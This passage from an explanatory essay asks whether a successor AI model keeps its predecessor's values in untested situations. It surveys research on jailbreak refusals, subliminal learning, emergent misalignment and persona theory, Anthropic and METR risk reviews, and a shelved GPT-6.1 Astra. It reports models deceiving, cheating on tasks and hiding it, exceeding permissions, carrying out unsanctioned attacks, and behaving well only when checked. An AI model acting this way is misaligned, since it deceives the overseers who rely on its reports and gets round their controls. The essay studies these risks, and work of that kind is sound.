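Judging whether one sentence implies another involves no conflict of values. Refusing harmful requests comes closer to involving one. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals vary when researchers repeat the training of small language models. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse. D'Amour and colleagues, among others, had already found that models differing only in their random seed could reach nearly the same overall accuracy while disagreeing on individual predictions and on measures of bias, and Chang and colleagues asked whether the same was true of refusals.

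Researchers pretrained three models on each of 25 collections of data, then fine-tuned two copies of each model on the same safety data. This gave 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each one. They then calculated how closely these rates correlated between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates rise and fall together exactly from prompt to prompt, and 0 means they show no such tendency.

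| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretrained model, with a different order of fine-tuning examples | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| Pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither pretraining data nor seed | 0.779 |

The 0.844 correlation comes from a single data collection. In that same collection, the correlations in the rows above and below it were 0.985 and 0.814. All the models had the same safety training, which may help explain why even the lowest correlation is fairly high.

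Repeating pretraining caused most of the drop, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Reusing the same seed, which kept the starting weights and the order of the data the same, helped only slightly, because graphics processors don't always get identical results from identical calculations. Sharing only the starting weights had no detectable effect, since pairs that did so correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither the weights nor the data order.

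Sharing a recipe had more effect on the overall rate of failures. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often they failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the fine-tuning seed for 19%, though the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. A shared recipe may therefore help a developer predict how often a successor will fail, but it would help much less in predicting which requests the successor will fail on, which is what someone asking about situation 8 needs to know.

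These models were far smaller than commercial ones. Repeating the experiment at a larger scale would be expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of processor time. The program that judged the answers also missed many refusals, although the researchers' own labels for four models showed the same pattern. A model has to recognize a disguised request before it can refuse it, so some of the differences may reflect ability rather than values.

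Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network agreed closely here but much less on McCoy's swapped sentences. This is probably because the safety data included many jailbreaks, so training largely determined how the models respond to such prompts, whereas a shortcut and a grammatical rule fit McCoy's training data almost equally well. If this explanation is right, a shared pretrained model is good evidence about situations that resemble the fine-tuning data, and weaker evidence about situations where those data fit several rules. Situation 8 is the second kind if somebody checked every risky request during training.

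Small differences in training can also affect refusals more than one would expect from the 0.984. Chang and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which branches of one pretraining run differed only in the last 1% of their text, yet refused differently after identical fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares models fine-tuned with the same data and settings but five different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

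### Paths between two sets of weights

A developer who has both systems' weights can examine them for signs of a shared strategy. If the two networks have the same architecture, the developer can mix their weights in any proportion, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other. The mixtures form a straight line between the two networks, so researchers call the networks linearly connected if every mixture still does well on ordinary examples.

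*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined fine-tuned text classifiers on three tasks. The models fell into clusters: those in the same cluster were linearly connected, while mixtures of models from different clusters did badly. The clusters corresponded to different ways of generalizing. On the task McCoy used, one cluster treated sentences as unordered collections of words, and another used syntactic rules. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that dividing McCoy's 100 models by connectivity gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by accuracy on the shortcut examples.

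This is encouraging because the developer needs only ordinary examples to test the mixtures. Someone who had never thought of swapping subject and object could still have discovered that the 100 models fell into two groups. A low-error path between a successor and its predecessor would be some evidence that they also agree in situations nobody thought of.

The evidence can mislead in both directions. For example, suppose a tiny network returns x + wc, where c is 0 if somebody checks its action and 1 if nobody does. The predecessor has w = 0 and the successor has w = 5. If c is 0 in every test, the two networks and all those with w between 0 and 5 give identical answers, so the tests show no change anywhere along the path from one to the other. But when nobody checks, the predecessor's and successor's answers differ by 5.

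Suppose a network returns a × b × x. It returns x when a and b are both 1, and also when both are −1. Halfway between these two networks, a and b are both 0, so the output is always 0. Performance therefore drops along the straight path between the two networks, even though they behave identically on every input.

We would need experiments to learn how often large networks resemble either example, and Juneja and colleagues studied only text classifiers. In practice, a developer also can't average the weights of a predecessor and its successor if they differ in size or design.

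### Training on the predecessor's outputs

A developer might instead try to pass on the predecessor's values directly by training the successor on text the predecessor wrote. Experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 suggest that such text can pass on traits it doesn't mention. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on those sequences, which never mentioned cats, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class, and also showed it in a smaller open model.

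A simple model shows how this could happen and why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose one weight, w, adds 2w to a network's number outputs and 3w to its enthusiasm for cats. Teacher and student both start with w = 0. Something raises the teacher's w to 0.1, which shifts its numbers by 0.2. Training the student to match those numbers raises its w to 0.1 too, which increases its enthusiasm for cats by 0.3. If the student were wired differently, so that w lowered enthusiasm for cats, training on the same numbers would make it less enthusiastic about them.

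The reasoning extends to networks with many weights. Let d be the small change that separates the teacher's weights from the shared starting point, and let J be the table of how strongly each weight affects each output on the training inputs. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and d is

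d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. Whatever the training inputs are about, the student's first step has no component pointing away from the teacher's change. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the calculation no longer applies, because the teacher's J and the student's are then different tables.

The calculation covers only small changes and doesn't show how much the student will change. It also fits the cat experiment only loosely, because an instruction gave the teacher its trait without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur when developers train all of a successor's weights.

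Where the effect occurs, it could carry a predecessor's caution into situations that the training text never mentions. It could also carry over a flaw that nobody has noticed, such as a tendency to cheat when nobody checks. Removing every mention of cheating from the text might not prevent this. The two systems would then match in every test and in situation 8, where both would misbehave even though there had been no value drift.

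### How Anthropic has used similarity to earlier models

Developers already use arguments of this kind. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Part of the case was that Opus 4 resembled earlier models, especially Claude Sonnet 3.7.

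Anthropic wrote that its earlier models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing and wide public use. If its training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, it would have expected to see clear differences after release. It had seen none in Sonnet 3.7, which gave it "some hope" about the similarly trained Opus 4. The predecessor's record in deployment is useful evidence because it covers many situations that no tester would have devised. But it is less informative about situations that are rare, or that only a more capable model would get into.

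Anthropic also limited which later models its conclusion covered. It described alignment as "very sensitive to the details of finetuning" and wanted at least a partial new audit of every newly fine-tuned model, except for small patches that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and that it did not expect to change alignment. It would doubt the conclusion for a model with five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning, or with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. After a light audit, Anthropic judged that the conclusion covered Claude Opus 4.1. It excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 because Sonnet had additional capabilities and both models were more aware of being tested.

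METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how much weight it gave the similarity argument compared with other evidence. METR was also concerned that reinforcement learning might have taught Opus 4 to cheat and hide it, because Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught. But METR itself relied partly on experience with previous models when it judged serious hidden misalignment unlikely.

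The review also gives a reason to check any claim that two models had the same training. Anthropic at first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning.

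Anthropic relied on similarity again in 2026, when it described Claude Opus 4.6 as "sufficiently similar" to Opus 4.5 that dangerous, coherent goals were very unlikely. METR replied in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the changes in scale and training were plausibly too significant for Opus 4.5's behavior to provide strong assurance. METR rated this a minor issue and still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer can't have that evidence about the successor before releasing it.

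METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a close successor will behave the same way.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A clearer case came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*,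 OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal report did not identify.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* notes that the model was also better at complex tasks and less inclined to stop before finishing. A model that keeps going when it should ask permission has put completing the task ahead of staying within its instructions, so this looks like a change in values as well as ability. Training against stopping early may have caused the change, but that is a guess. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

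A developer who relied only on the similarity in training would have released the model. Behavioral comparison caught the change because OpenAI had tests for whether the model was honest and stayed within its permissions. We can't tell from this case how many changes such comparisons miss.

By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for repeated successes, if five faithful successors were followed by a changed one, the chance that the next would be faithful would fall from 6/7 to 6/8, or 75%. But a developer can't be sure that the first five were faithful, only that nobody has found a difference.

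### New reinforcement learning and greater capability

The argument from shared training is strongest when the successor comes from the same pretrained model, has had only light further fine-tuning, and can do little that its predecessor couldn't. Pretraining again weakens the argument, as the refusal experiments suggest. Two other changes weaken it more, and both are common when a company wants a better model.

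New reinforcement learning can change the priorities that the argument assumes are the same. Developers who fine-tune a model on written examples choose the answers it should imitate, but when they reward results instead, the model may reach those results in a way nobody intended. Suppose the successor practices on thousands of difficult coding jobs, and the scoring program checks whether the code works but not whether the model used a forbidden password. Training will then favor using the password, a pressure that was absent from the predecessor's training. The effect may not stay within coding, since narrow training sometimes causes broader misbehavior, known as emergent misalignment. In that case, the predecessor's ten thousand refusals in situation 8 are evidence only of what the old training produced.

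A successor with the same values can still behave worse if it is more capable. If the predecessor never finds the password, its clean record doesn't show what it would have done with it, and a successor with identical values might find and use the password every day. Anthropic's case for Opus 4 rested partly on the model's unreliability at complex tasks, and that reassurance doesn't carry over to a more capable successor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states a similar limit for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models and so does not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview.

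Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more willing to attack, better at completing an attack, or both, and it can be hard to separate the two effects afterwards.

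A developer could reduce this confusion by changing one thing at a time. It could apply the new reinforcement learning to the predecessor's pretrained model, and separately apply the old fine-tuning to the new pretrained model, before combining the two changes. If only the first model starts exceeding its permissions, the new reinforcement learning is the likely cause. This would take more compute than training the successor once, and it would reveal only changes that the developer's tests can detect.

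## Do regularities in how networks generalize reach unforeseen situations?

A developer who trains a model with a single change can learn what that change did to that model. Researchers who study many networks can investigate which rule training tends to produce when several fit the data equally well. If they find a reliable tendency, a developer can use it to predict what a successor will do in untested situations.

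In the eight-situation example, the six matches don't show whether the successor refuses every risky request from an unauthorized user or only those that somebody checks. Evidence that training usually produces the first kind of rule would be a reason to expect the successor to refuse in situation 8.

### A preference for simple functions

Researchers have measured one such tendency in small networks. They take an untrained network, set its weights at random and record its output for every possible input. This list of outputs is the function those weights compute. They repeat this many times to learn how often random weights produce each function.

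Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis did this in a 2019 paper, using functions that turn a row of yes/no inputs into a yes/no answer. As *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts, they concluded that networks generalize well because they favor simple functions and real data tend to have simple descriptions. Their result was that

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The symbol ≲ means "roughly at most". If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit on P(f), so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. No program can calculate true Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers instead measured how far a compression method can shorten the list of the function's outputs.

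Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, then asked whether this preference makes networks generalize. They used networks that take seven yes/no values as input, which allows 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10^38 functions. They trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 training examples, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the rest. The trained networks did far better than chance when the correct function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex.

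They could also weaken the preference for simple functions. In networks with a certain type of unit, starting from more widely spread random weights makes complex functions more likely. These networks generalized much worse on simple targets, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. This is because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. Unless the probability of each function falls about as fast as K increases, complex functions are more likely in total than simple ones.

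Developers don't set weights at random, but in a 2021 comparison that Mingard and colleagues cite, and in one of their own, ordinary training found each function about as often as random sampling did among the weights that fit the training data. They also found similar patterns in networks that classify small images of digits and objects, though those networks were too large for the full calculation.

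None of these networks was a language model, and Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 comes from biases that go well beyond a preference for simplicity. The missing inputs were also of the same general kind as the training inputs, unlike the unchecked risky requests in the eight-situation example.

### Does simplicity favor kept values?

In the example, simplicity seems to favor the predecessor's rule. "Refuse if the request is risky and the user is unauthorized" has two conditions, and the rival rule adds a third, that somebody is checking. Suppose the third condition adds five bits to the rule's description and a is 1. If both rules are about as likely as the formula allows, the predecessor's rule is initially 2^5 = 32 times as likely as its rival. The six matches don't change these odds, so if these are the only two candidates, the successor has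 about a 97% chance of refusing in situation 8.

That calculation depends on the language used to describe the rules. It assumes that the network already represents "risky", "unauthorized" and "checked" as separate features, so that each takes only a few bits to specify. If the network instead has a good representation of what the person checking would approve of, then "do whatever the checker would approve of" is a very short rule. It covers refusals, politeness, the length of answers and everything else that training rewarded, and it requires nothing when nobody is checking. The predecessor's values might need a much longer description, with many conditions and exceptions.

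When Mingard and colleagues used half the inputs to train networks with a strong preference for simple functions, the function the networks learned most often was usually simpler than the correct one. A successor might therefore learn a simplified version of its predecessor's rule that leaves out a rare but important exception.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this could happen even when the training data fully specify the right behavior. They draw on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of how certain learners, including neural networks, choose between solutions. Suppose a simple solution makes slightly more errors than an accurate but complicated one. Let D be the extra loss (a measure of error) per training example, and C the difference in complexity, in the theory's own measure. For a Bayesian learner with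 n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the simple solution is roughly

C ln n − D n.

If C is 10 and D is 0.001, this is positive until n reaches about 117,000. The learner prefers the simple, wrong solution until it has about that many examples, then switches to the accurate one.

If two rules fit the training data equally well, as they do when no training example resembles situation 8, D is zero. The odds in favor of the simpler rule are then about n^C, or a million to one with C at 1 and a million examples. More data of the same kind would make the learner more certain of the simpler rule, whether or not it is faithful.

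Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is not Bayesian inference. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks approached a simpler solution first and a more complicated one later, roughly in line with the formula, but they don't claim to know what large models do. They conclude that developers need a theory linking patterns in the training data to structures inside the network, and those structures to behavior in new settings. They compare AI development today to that of early steam engines, which people built by trial and error until higher pressures and temperatures made thermodynamics necessary for safety. Such a theory would let a developer calculate which rule is simpler for a given network, instead of guessing from the length of each rule in English.

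People can easily guess wrong about how a network will generalize, as an older video game study by Langosco and colleagues shows. Their agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters. It had kept its abilities while pursuing the wrong goal, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. The agent's rule was simple, as a preference for simplicity would predict. But a person who sees a coin as an object worth having may not notice that "go right" is simpler for a network that receives only pixels.

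### Preferences and mistakes

A developer might also take the simplest explanation of a system's behavior as a guide to its values. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued against this in a 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were mainly concerned with people, who often act against their own preferences.

They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and includes whatever biases and blunders the agent has. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy at all, each of these explanations fits perfectly:

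1. The agent is fully rational, and R rewards it for doing exactly what it does.
2. The agent's planner ignores R and produces the same actions whatever R is.
3. The agent is fully anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by its own standards, and R penalizes exactly what it does.

Each of these absurd explanations needs only a description of the policy and a few fixed lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because p and R together have to generate the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation people would find sensible has to specify separately what the agent wants and how it goes wrong, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs further assumptions, such as which kinds of behavior count as mistakes.

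To predict what the successor does in situation 8, a developer needs to know its policy, but not which parts of that policy reflect wants and which reflect errors. The distinction matters when the successor is more capable than the predecessor. Suppose the predecessor occasionally helped with something dangerous. If that was a mistake, a more capable successor with the same values should do it less often. But if the predecessor put being helpful ahead of avoiding harm, the successor might do it just as often and cause more damage. Simplicity alone isn't enough to determine which outcome to expect.

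### When narrow training spreads

Researchers have also found regularities in language models by experiment, without starting from a theory of simplicity. The best known of these came as a surprise. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. Nature published their study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

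According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. These answers included the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. According to Nature Asia's English release, it was still unclear how the behavior spreads between tasks.

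In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with other kinds of bad answers. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect advice. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Incorrect advice in any field caused broad misalignment, but correct advice did not. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

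The effect did not depend on earlier safety training, since a version of GPT-4o without that training showed it too. Wang and colleagues also produced it in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by using reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so the researchers inferred that broad misalignment must be easy for training to reach, perhaps because the model already represents it.

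To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They selected the ten of its 2.1 million features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was usually active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm.

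One possible explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many sorts of characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad car advice may then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, and those characters also behave badly in other ways.

### How regular is the spread?

Later experiments mostly support this picture. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects, while fine-tuning on good examples rarely produced misaligned answers. In every model, features for manipulation, sarcasm, role-play and getting around restrictions became more active, and features for refusal and empathy became less active. However, most of the features that changed had no apparent connection with alignment.

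A feature found by examining a misaligned model might be a symptom of the misalignment rather than a cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying the relevant directions in the network before any misaligned version exists. The researchers then intervened on those directions and compared the results with those of intervening on random ones, which gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation would.

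How far the misalignment spreads also depends on the task. In an artificial dataset with five subjects, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that the effects of bad training in one subject spread much more to the others when the model had learned that subject well than when it had learned it poorly. If this holds for large models, misalignment might spread further in a more capable successor, which has learned more tasks well.

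*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more skeptical. It also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but found that the effect was very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of that effect came from a difference in answer length. When answers were the same length, models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This is a reason for caution about quick cures, including the finding by Wang and colleagues that 120 examples of secure code realigned their model. *An Emergent Mirage* also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with the intervention results.

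A developer in 2024 who relied on what researchers then knew would probably have expected training on insecure code to change little besides how a model writes code, and would have been badly wrong. A developer today who learns that a successor's training rewarded bad answers in one field has good reason to expect trouble in others, even before running any tests. The history of emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that researchers can mispredict how networks generalize, and that they can use those mistakes to make better predictions.

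Their findings are still too coarse to predict what a model will do in situation 8. A model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time gives acceptable ones the other 80%. Wang and colleagues also found that different training sets led to different kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

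The pattern can also change when the training is more realistic. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems, which is closer to what a flawed scoring program might teach a commercial model. These models scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, but on other tests they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who looked only for the usual signs of emergent misalignment would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

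### Predicting from a character

Researchers at Anthropic have proposed a more general account of these results. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggest that a user who talks to an AI assistant is in effect talking to a character, "the Assistant", which the language model simulates much as an author writes a character in a story. The formal statement of the persona selection model makes four claims:

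1. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over characters.
2. Later training updates this distribution. Each example raises the probability of characters who would give that answer and lowers the probability of characters who would not.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine what the AI system does, so the way to predict its behavior is to ask what the Assistant would do.

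The second claim explains why, in a control experiment, training on the same insecure answers didn't cause broad misalignment when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code. As Marks and colleagues point out, someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, while someone who slips it in unasked is probably malicious or careless.

If this account is right, training in one kind of situation provides evidence about behavior in very different ones. Suppose the Assistant is either conscientious or careful only when watched. Both characters refuse risky requests when somebody checks, so those refusals don't change the odds between them. Suppose training also rewards reporting one's own unnoticed mistakes, which the conscientious character does with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Each such example multiplies the odds in favor of the conscientious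 character by four, and five independent examples multiply them by 1,024. These examples give the developer a reason to expect a refusal in situation 8, even though none of them contains a risky request.

This reasoning does not work well for a character who is careful only when watched and realizes that trainers see everything, because that character would also report its mistakes during training. The two probabilities would then be about the same, so the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues also think it goes too far to treat training as purely this kind of updating, because some features appear only in later training and trained models differ from pure predictors in other ways.

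Knowing which character a language model is imitating can help predict changes in behavior that ordinary testing would probably miss. Researchers trained a language model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. This is a real case of "good until condition C", where C is a date. A tester who tried thousands of requests without mentioning 1984 could have missed the change, but someone who knew the character and the films could have predicted it.

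### What would count against the persona model

Marks and colleagues say that behavior very unlike that of any real person, fictional character or other persona in the training text would count against their theory. They discuss several apparent examples but explain them in ways that fit the theory. A model that claims 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or that contradicts itself about 3 + 5, may be trying to simulate a sensible Assistant and failing, as an author might accidentally give a character a false belief. These explanations are plausible, but if every odd result counts as a failed attempt, nothing could refute the theory. It becomes a useful guide only when somebody specifies the character and predicts its behavior beforehand.

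They also leave open how much of a system's behavior the Assistant character explains. On one view, the underlying network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant, so it could drop the role in an extreme situation. On the opposite view, the network has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. On a view between these, training might add a mechanism that switches between characters. For instance, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character a user found most engaging, even though no single character aimed to keep users engaged.

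Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect characters to explain most of a model's behavior. Later training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and reusing a character it can already simulate is a simple way to fit the new data. The second reason again assumes that training favors simple solutions. Both reasons could weaken as companies do much more reinforcement learning, especially on tasks unlike anything people do. Marks and colleagues report that their account did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

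Knowing the character helps least when nothing in the training text resembles the situation. Marks and colleagues list coordinating with many copies of oneself among the traits that seldom appear in fiction. OpenAI's agents faced almost exactly this situation in July 2026, when hundreds of them found one another on a message board. Asking what a helpful, ethical assistant would do suggests that they would refuse to attack another company, but most of the active agents joined in. A supporter could say that training had selected a different character, or that the crowd brought out a conformist one. Either explanation may be true, but it wouldn't have helped a developer much unless someone had proposed it before the attack.

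### When agreement follows a line

Regularities can also be numerical laws. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues studied hundreds of independently trained image classifiers on more than 20 sets of shifted data, such as ordinary photographs with artificial fog added. Other researchers had already plotted networks' accuracy on shifted images against their accuracy on ordinary ones and found that, after a standard rescaling, the points often lie close to a straight line, so one accuracy predicts the other. Baek and colleagues found that agreement, the share of images to which two networks give the same label, often follows nearly the same line.

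This is useful because measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the right labels. For a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary images, the line for accuracy predicts about 87% accuracy on the foggy images, and the line for agreement predicts about 88%. On shifts where the pattern held, the full method's estimates of error were off by two percentage points or less on average.

The table gives R², which is 1 when all points lie exactly on a line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

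| Shifted data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected version of a standard image set (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife photographs from camera traps | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Images of cancer tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The pattern failed for the last two. On the cancer images, networks with the same ordinary accuracy varied widely in accuracy on the shifted data, so ordinary accuracy did little to predict shifted accuracy. But the pattern failed for agreement and accuracy together, so a user can detect the failure without labels by checking whether agreement still follows a line.

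The law is of limited help in comparing a predecessor with its successor because it requires a sample of inputs from the new setting, and a developer who has such a sample can run both systems on it and count the disagreements. If nobody has thought of the setting, the developer has no sample and cannot tell whether the setting resembles the fog or the cancer images. The law also describes only overall rates, not which inputs two systems disagree on.

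### Induction one level up

A skeptic can object that all of these regularities also rest on induction. Researchers observe how some networks generalize and conclude that the next one will generalize the same way. The successor is a new network, so a developer who relies on these regularities has replaced one doubtful inference, from tested situations to untested ones, with another, from studied networks to an unstudied one.

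The objection is correct, so a regularity cannot logically exclude drift and could support only a modest statistical claim against it. If researchers trained 100 independent networks by one process and all of them followed a regularity, then under the 3/n rule, up to 3% of further networks from that process could still break it. This figure would apply to the successor only if the successor came from the same process.

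But a study of many trained systems can provide better evidence than the successor's test record, because it can deliberately include cases like situation 8, which the record lacks. Researchers could train a hundred small models whose risky requests are always checked, then remove the checks and count how many still refuse. This would measure how the models behave in a situation their original tests didn't cover.

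Researchers can also search deliberately for exceptions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a way for a model to learn one narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. They varied the learning schedule, hoping that training would settle on a different solution, but found no strong case in which a model fit the narrow data as well or better and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that they could use a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The failed search is stronger evidence for the regularity than the same number of routine repetitions, because the researchers were trying to find a case where it failed. But the search covered learning schedules for one narrow task, and *An Emergent Mirage*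 found a weakness elsewhere by looking at the length of answers.

In a fairer test, one team would train a model and predict its behavior from known regularities, while a second team devised situations that the first team's tests would never have generated. If the predictions were right in all 60 of 60 independent situations, the 3/n rule would put the error rate at no more than about 5% for situations devised in that way. The second team could still include only situations that somebody had thought of, so it might also have missed the July message board.

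The successor may also differ from every network in the studies, most likely because its developer used more reinforcement learning. The developer can partly investigate this in advance by training smaller models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and checking whether the regularity weakens. If it does, the developer knows not to rely on it for the successor. If the regularity holds at every amount tried, the developer still has to extrapolate to a larger model, but can do so from a measured trend.

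## Can knowledge of the internal mechanism cover cases no one tested?

A trend across many networks shows only what is probable for the next one. But a developer can also examine the successor's own weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output. If one computation determines whether the successor refuses, a developer who understands that computation can work out whether the successor would refuse in a situation nobody has tested.

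In the eight-situation example, suppose the predecessor calculates

3 × risky + 2 × unauthorized − 4,

where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, and refuses when the total is above zero. Only a risky request from an unauthorized user gets there, with 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The successor calculates the same total but subtracts another 2 when nobody checks. It gives the same answer as the predecessor in all six tested situations, but it complies in situation 8, where its total is −1.

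A developer who can read the formula will see the extra term without running situation 8. A developer who could see only the totals would still know that something had changed. In situation 4, which the developers did test, the request is harmless, unauthorized and unchecked. The predecessor's total is −2 and the successor's is −4, but both comply, so a behavioral comparison records a match.

Neural networks don't come with labeled formulas, so somebody has to recover them. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

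### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the formula for a very small network. They trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the correct answer is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It memorized those first, and only much later in training did it get nearly all the others right. By then it worked like this:

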